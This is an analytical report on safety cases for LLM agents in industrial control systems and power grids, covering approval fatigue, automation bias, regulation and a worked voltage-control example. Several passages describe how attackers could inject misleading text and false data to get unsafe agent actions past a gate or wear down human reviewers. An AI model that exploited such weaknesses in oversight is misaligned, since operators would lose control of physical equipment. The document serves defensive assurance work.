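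Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it used the study to justify replacing routine approval with its own classifier. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Control-room operators know their plant and may face injury or prosecution if they make a mistake, so the 13.6 per cent figure should not be applied to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure.

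Setting rules in advance does not help if the rules only tell the agent to ask later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users wrote 140 rules for an agent, 114 of which told it to ask each time. The agent still carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. A plant could avoid relying on these approvals for the most dangerous actions by forbidding them outright.

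The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that frequent prompts showing a command but not its effect lead users to approve everything automatically. A tank operator learns less from "Open the inlet to 80 per cent" than from "the level will reach the alarm in 12 minutes".

### Automation bias and loss of attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

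Pilots showed a similar pattern in a small experiment on choosing an alternative airport, reported in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024). Without AI support, one of eight pilots chose an unsuitable airport without considering the traffic there. With three versions of AI support that recommended this airport, the counts were six, four and three of eight. With groups this small, only the largest of these differences is hard to explain by chance.

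*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that four other studies, all with experts doing realistic tasks, found no automation bias. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the answer. This is a good reason to doubt that results from ordinary users apply to trained operators. But the radiologists were experts too, so an operator cannot assume that expertise is enough to prevent automation bias.

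Adding a second person may not prevent automation bias. *Check the box!* describes flight-simulator experiments in which crews were as prone to it as individuals. People did better when they were responsible for the outcome, or when instructors had warned them about the bias and told them to verify the system.

As an AI system becomes more reliable, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people monitor automation less carefully when it seldom fails. If an agent makes 20 proposals a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, its supervisor will see a dangerous one only about every 50 days, and by then may be approving proposals out of habit.

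Long periods of monitoring can also leave operators unprepared to take over, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 as examples. Operators who have not been controlling the process must work out what it is doing before they can decide how to correct it.

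### Alarm floods and the time to decide

Approval is hardest during an emergency, when the person approving must also respond to alarms. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recreated this problem using a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. For 18 minutes, the assumed time for a field worker to make the repair, the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, were in four groups with different kinds of support, and one group's support included AI advice.

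If an operator in that position also had to approve an agent's proposals, and each took two minutes to check, nine proposals would take up all 18 minutes and leave no time for the alarms. Approving without checking would save time but provide no protection. The system also needs a rule for unanswered requests. If they go ahead automatically, a flood of requests would let actions through unchecked. If they lapse, the agent may be unable to help when help is most needed.

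*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and concludes that sending more decisions to a person can make a system less safe. Suppose one guardrail refers five actions a day to a person, including 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, and the person catches 80 per cent of those. Together they stop 72 per cent of dangerous actions. If another guardrail refers 500 actions a day, including every dangerous one, but the tired reviewer catches only 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, the share stopped falls to 10 per cent.

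An attacker may cause this fatigue on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. It also cites Microsoft's proposal to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. This would reduce the workload, but the system may fail to recognise those actions if its data are false.

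### When human approval adds protection

A human reviewer helps most when they have access to information that the AI system and its gate lack. An operator who can check an independent meter, phone a worker on site or look at the equipment may catch a false reading that passed every automated check, while one who reads only the agent's summary will probably make the same mistake as the agent. Checking also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

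The operator also needs enough time, and few enough requests, to examine each one. Human approval therefore suits slow decisions, such as whether to take a transformer out of service tomorrow, better than emergency voltage control. For faster processes, people can set the limits in advance and let an automatic safeguard enforce them.

Human approval should require operators to exercise judgement. GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), operators keep full control over which plan to carry out. Comparing plans may keep them more involved than pressing an approval button. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, although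 many of those rejections may reflect preference rather than danger.

The approver also needs the authority to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the approver have the expertise to judge the AI system's work and not benefit from approving it. A shift manager with a production target may not meet the second condition. Refusal must also leave the plant in a safe state, or the approver will feel pressure to approve a doubtful action because doing nothing looks worse.

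Companies can test whether human approval works by inserting known errors into the AI system's output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes such exercises for military operators, who would find the mistakes by comparing the AI system's conclusions with other data. In a plant, the false proposal must have no connection to the equipment, so that approving it does no harm. The drills should also take place during busy shifts and after long quiet periods, when attention is most likely to fail.

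If an operator catches 30 planted errors in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that their miss rate is at most about 10 per cent (by the 3/n rule). That would support claiming a tenfold reduction in risk, but only for errors like the planted ones, and only if the operator does not know when a drill is happening.

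## What should an operator have to show before relying on AI in a control system?

Drills with planted errors give an operator evidence about the people who approve an AI system's actions. The operator also needs evidence about the model, the gate, the measurements and the fallback, and has to decide how much is enough. Laws and official guidance only partly settle how much is enough, because the advice on AI in control systems is voluntary and most of the binding rules either do not apply yet or do not mention AI.

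### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need, because AI adds complexity and may give intruders new ways in.

The agencies advise keeping LLMs away from safety decisions mainly because the models may fabricate answers. LLMs are also often opaque, so auditors may be unable to find out why a system made a particular decision. The agencies do not rule out other uses of AI in OT, but they attach conditions.

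Owners should limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Where AI changes control logic, they should add points at which a person can step in, for example when the process passes a threshold. Every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how poor the AI system's output must be to trigger that switch. They should also add AI system failures to their safety procedures and incident plans.

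The agencies prefer that owners send data out to the AI system rather than give it a permanent route into the control network. Owners should log the AI system's inputs and outputs under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of staff and other machines. They should also ask suppliers to disclose AI features, to warn them if a model is found to give improper advice, and to let them switch features off. Testing should start on dedicated equipment and move to hardware-in-the-loop tests before anyone tries the system on a working plant.

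None of this is binding, and the guidance contains few numbers. In its example of a system that predicts generator failures, the fictional owner aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, but requires only that false alarms be "rare" and sets no limit on missed failures. A company could also follow the advice on human oversight by appointing a reviewer who, like the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, approves nearly everything.

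### Planning to run without outside help

On 5 May 2026 CISA launched the CI Fortify initiative, which asks infrastructure operators to prepare for a conflict. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should assume that telephone, internet and supplier services may be unreliable and that intruders may already have some access to operational technology.

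The plan has two parts, isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting OT from business and outside networks while still supplying the most important customers. In the trade magazine POWER, JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense quotes the aim as "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated". Recovery covers what happens if isolation fails. Operators should document their systems, back up important files and practise replacing equipment or running by hand. They also need a plan for software that won't restart without contacting a licensing server.

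On 28 July, ASD's ACSC (2026), CISA and other partners published further guidance, with steps for isolating vital systems. A control network may depend on office computers for routine services such as checking passwords or synchronising clocks. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water companies to find and remove any dependency that would break isolation, test their isolation plan in stages and keep a paper copy.

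CI Fortify is also advice, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to be hard to ignore after an incident, when regulators, insurers or courts ask what a company had prepared for (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026).

Where an AI model runs matters when a plant is isolated from outside networks. An LLM in a supplier's data centre will stop working as soon as the plant disconnects, and a model on site may also stop if it needs an outside server. The operator would then lose the AI system during an attack, when staff are busiest, and might have to manage without it for months. A fallback that lasts only a few hours does not meet CISA's planning assumption.

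### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For safety components of critical infrastructure, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in lifts and other products already covered by certain EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028.

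From then on, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the system against errors and manipulation. Companies that use these systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no figure, such as a maximum unsafe-approval rate.

Systems already in use on the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of an existing model, so a supplier could introduce a design in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. Replacing an agent's language model would presumably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether smaller updates would.

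The duties depend on whether a system is a safety component. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The regulation's introductory text excludes systems intended only for purposes such as user assistance, optimisation or automation.

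The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret these rules but are not binding. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the infrastructure category applies only if the company using the system is an officially designated critical entity. The same AI system could therefore be high-risk at a large water company and fall outside the category at a small one.

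Some of the draft examples are hard to reconcile because in practice they could describe the same product. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but excludes one that detects them for a human operator to check.

The page also excludes a system that warns a control centre of likely outages, partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings. Operators who have learned to rely on such a system could take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

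An LLM agent that adjusts grid voltage would fall between these examples. Its supplier could call it an optimisation tool that lets more solar power through, and the draft would exclude such a tool. But the agent's failure could damage customers' equipment, and the definition also covers parts whose failure endangers property. The physical risk is the same under either label, so the label should not determine how much evidence a company collects.

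Machines such as industrial robots come under a separate binding law, the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The 2026 changes moved the detailed AI requirements for machines out of the AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near will therefore have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements at least a year before the detailed AI requirements have to apply.

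### What North American regulators require

NERC's reliability standards bind the companies that run the North American transmission grid. They mostly specify results, such as keeping the grid stable after the loss of any one line, and they apply regardless of what software a company uses. If an AI agent causes a violation, the company remains responsible.

NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, as the American Public Power Association reports, but a white paper creates no obligations. Its highest-level alert of 2026 on a related subject, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), covers the risks that data centres and other large computing loads pose to the grid, not AI that controls the grid.

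Nuclear rules are stricter about separation. US regulations have long required that a reactor's protection system still work after a failure in the ordinary control system. This binding requirement makes it hard to justify an AI controller that shares equipment with the protection system. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States published joint advice recommending that developers of AI for nuclear use start from established safety engineering and consider how much autonomy the AI system has and what its failure could cause.

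### What an assurance case contains

Since no regulator supplies a complete test, an operator has to make its own argument that a particular use is acceptable. Engineers call this an assurance case. It contains a claim, an argument for the claim, the evidence behind each step, and the conditions that would undermine the argument, often called defeaters.

For the petrol tank, the claim might be that it will overflow no more than once in 20,000 years. The argument is that the level control and the operator together fail about once a century, and that the trip fails on at most one demand in 200. The evidence is failure records and yearly tests. Two possible defeaters are that the trip uses the same gauge as the controller and that staff have bypassed the trip. The company has to show that neither is true and that it would find out if either became true, or else weaken the claim.

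A company can misuse an assurance case to justify a decision it has already made. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A company can reduce this risk by asking people outside the project to look for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong), and by deciding before the tests which results would count as failure.

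### A case for an agent that adjusts voltage

Suppose a company wants an LLM agent to help manage voltage on one local grid with many solar panels. The agent reads the state estimate, forecasts and work orders, and proposes about 20 actions a day. A gate checks each proposal against smart meters that report through a separate network. Voltage must not exceed 1.050, or 5 per cent above nominal. (The company would make a similar case for low voltage.)

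The claim is that, in ordinary operation, the agent's actions will push a customer's voltage above 1.050 no more than once a year, and that nobody will be able to use the agent to push it above 1.055 during an attack.

| Item | What the company commits to | Source of the evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The agent may move the transformer setting by one step, which changes the voltage by 0.6 per cent, or change one site's solar export limit by up to a tenth. The total change in any hour is at most 1 per cent. | Engineers from outside the project inspect the gate and every route to the equipment. | The agent can also reach the equipment through a supplier's remote access. |
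| Harm limit | Separate protection disconnects solar equipment if the voltage rises much further. | Technicians test the protection on site. | Someone can change the protection settings remotely. |
| Measurements | The smart meters read at most 0.003 too low. | The meter department supplies calibration records, and security testers examine the network. | The meters and solar equipment share an account or network. |
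| Predictions | The twin predicts each voltage change to within 0.001. | Engineers compare predictions with measured responses. | The records put a solar site on the wrong phase. |
| Unsafe approvals | The gate approves at most 0.9 per cent of unsafe proposals. | An independent team tests the gate on a separate simulator. | The simulator and the twin share the same mistake. |
| False rejections | The gate rejects at most 5 per cent of safe proposals. | The company runs a trial with the agent disconnected from the equipment. | Staff approve rejected actions out of habit. |
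| Fallback | A conventional controller takes over within two minutes and restores fixed export limits. | Staff practise the handover every month, and once a year with outside connections cut. | The controller needs a server outside the plant. |

The figures are invented, but the company can derive targets like these from its own tolerance for harm.

Suppose the trial lasts 90 days and produces 1,800 proposals, of which 18 would have pushed the voltage over the limit. That is 1 per cent, or 73 a year. But 18 cases give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6 per cent, or about 115 a year. To keep the voltage from exceeding the limit more than once a year, the gate may approve at most one in 115 unsafe proposals, or 0.9 per cent.

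To support that target by the 3/n rule, the team needs to test the gate on about 345 different unsafe proposals and see it approve none. One wrong approval would raise the upper bound to about 1.4 per cent, and the gate would fail. This standard is demanding, since an ordinary gate with honest data approved about 3 per cent of unsafe requests in Xia's simulation, though he deliberately chose difficult ones. At that rate, the company could expect three or four excesses a year.

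The false-rejection target depends on how many rejected proposals staff can review. If they have time to examine one properly each day, the gate may reject about one safe proposal in 20. Actions that lower an excessive voltage need more than a low average rejection rate, because rejecting even one leaves customers exposed to that voltage. The company therefore leaves urgent corrections to the conventional controller, which works without the agent or the gate.

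### Which attacker should the case assume?

The 0.9 per cent target covers unsafe proposals that arise by accident. An attacker can produce as many as the system will accept, so the second part of the claim needs to describe what the attacker knows and controls.

CISA and ASD's ACSC expect AI-enabled attacks on industrial systems to become more common as companies deploy more AI. Castellanos writes that AI already helps intruders scan for exposed equipment and exploit newly published weaknesses sooner. He works for a security vendor and so has a commercial interest in the warning, but it is consistent with the agencies' view.

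If AI makes unfamiliar systems easier to study, a company can no longer argue that nobody would bother to learn how its small grid works. Its case should therefore assume that the attacker knows the design of the agent and the gate, and can practise offline on copies of them any number of times. Cryptographers have made a similar assumption since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

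An attacker still needs access to a system that uses AI, so the case can include limits on what the attacker controls. Here the attacker can falsify all the data from the solar equipment and insert text into any document the agent reads, but cannot alter the smart meters, the grid records or the gate. The company needs evidence for each of these limits. For example, if the same contractor maintains the meters and the solar equipment with one password, the company can no longer assume that the meters are out of the attacker's reach.

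CISA's planning assumption is harsher: an intruder is already inside OT and might change the gate or send commands directly. No test of the agent can support the claim against this attacker. The company should list such an intrusion as a defeater and disconnect the agent at the first sign of one. Because the company may miss the signs, as the smaller Polish heat plant did, it also needs protection that nobody can change over a network.

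An independent team then runs adaptive tests with the same knowledge and access as the assumed attacker. It might have four weeks, full documentation and a separate simulator. Its attacks should combine false data with misleading text. The team counts an attack as successful only if the simulated voltage exceeds 1.055, whatever the agent writes. It should also report how long each successful attack took to develop, because the success rate alone does not measure the effort an attacker needs.

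Suppose the team gets 1.7 per cent of such dangerous requests past the gate, as happened with Xia's improved gate. If the attempts are independent and the company suspends the agent after three rejections, an attacker has about a 5 per cent chance of success. But if staff restart the agent every morning, three attempts a day for 20 days would raise that chance to 64 per cent. The company should therefore require an investigation before each restart, although the claim that nobody can exceed 1.055 would still be false.

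### What happens when part of the case fails?

A failed test does not always mean abandoning the system. The company can look for a narrower use that the remaining evidence supports.

Suppose the successful attacks all involved export limits, because the effect of changing them is hard to predict. Moving the transformer setting by one step raises the voltage by about 0.006 whatever the solar equipment reports. The company could restrict the agent to single steps and allow a step up only when every smart meter reads 1.040 or less. Since a meter may read 0.003 too low, the highest possible voltage at a meter just after the step is

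1.040 + 0.003 + 0.006 = 1.049

This result does not depend on the agent, the twin or the solar data. It still leaves a margin of only 0.001 for increases in sunshine during the step, and none for unmetered places where the voltage is higher. In practice, the company might choose a threshold of 1.035. The company would also lose the ability to release more solar power, which may have been its main reason for wanting the agent.

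Other failures lead to different restrictions.

| What failed | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|
| The phase records for some solar sites are unreliable. | Change export limits only at sites that a crew has checked. |
| The smart meters are not independent of the solar equipment. | Advise a person, who takes a separate measurement before acting. |
| The gate rejects too many safe actions. | Act only at times when the voltage is well below the limit. |
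| The fallback stops working without outside connections. | Act only while a crew is available to control the voltage by hand. |
| The supplier can change the model without notice. | Advise only, until the supplier agrees to keep the version fixed. |

A company must also decide when to repeat the tests. It needs to test the agent again after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, even though the gate is the same. If an updated model made unsafe proposals 3 per cent of the time, there would be 219 a year. The gate could then be allowed to approve only one in 219, and showing that it met this limit would take about 660 error-free tests instead of 345.

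The company should retest the twin and the gate when new solar panels are connected or the wiring changes, and run another adaptive test when a new type of attack is published. It should also investigate if rejections suddenly increase or the measured voltage changes stop matching the predictions. Because the company may miss a gradual change, the approval should expire after a fixed period, such as a year.

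The case covers only one local grid. If the company installed the same system on 100 grids, it could expect up to 100 small excesses a year, and a shared fault might cause many of them on the same afternoon. If protection then disconnected solar equipment across a whole region, the lost generation could affect customers far beyond these grids. A wider rollout therefore needs its own claim about common-cause failures.

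### Should language models stay out of safety functions?

CISA and ASD's ACSC are the clearest opponents of letting LLMs make safety decisions. They warn that LLMs can fabricate answers and are hard to audit, and that linking actions more tightly can let one failure spread to others. The ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety gives their position some support, because it has no suitable requirements for the least verifiable technologies unless something prevents them from interfering with the safety function.

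Rafy and Xia accept LLM agents that propose grid actions, as long as a separate gate can reject those actions. Rafy argues that such a gate does not depend on the model's honesty or training, and Xia adds that the gate needs its own evidence. Zhang and colleagues go further in Grid-Agent and have an LLM agent help with the checking.

These positions are fairly close. Rafy and Xia do not propose replacing a trip or a protective relay with an LLM, and the agencies do not object to every use of AI in OT. Their main disagreement about the voltage agent would probably be whether a person has to approve each action. The agencies want a person in the loop when AI actively controls equipment, while Rafy's gate releases approved actions automatically.

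There is a reasonable case for releasing small, slow and reversible changes automatically if the gate has independent measurements and a tested fallback. A person who approves 20 routine proposals a day with no further information is unlikely to add much protection. A person with separate information should approve opening a transmission line before it happens, because the effects can spread within seconds. The agencies also have good reason to remain cautious because the published support for gates comes from simulations.

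A gate also cannot correct an agent's failure to propose a necessary action. If staff come to rely on the agent to notice a rising voltage, its failure to act becomes an unchecked safety decision. This is a strong argument for the agencies' position, and it is why the conventional controller handles urgent corrections in the voltage case.

The agencies also have the stronger argument where an LLM is part of the check. In the simulated nuclear control room, an adviser that ran on the same model as the operators did not protect them consistently. A company could still let an LLM object to actions that the gate has approved, as long as the LLM cannot overrule a rejection or block the fallback. Its objections might catch some mistakes but would also cause more false rejections, and the company should not count them towards the risk reduction in its assurance case.
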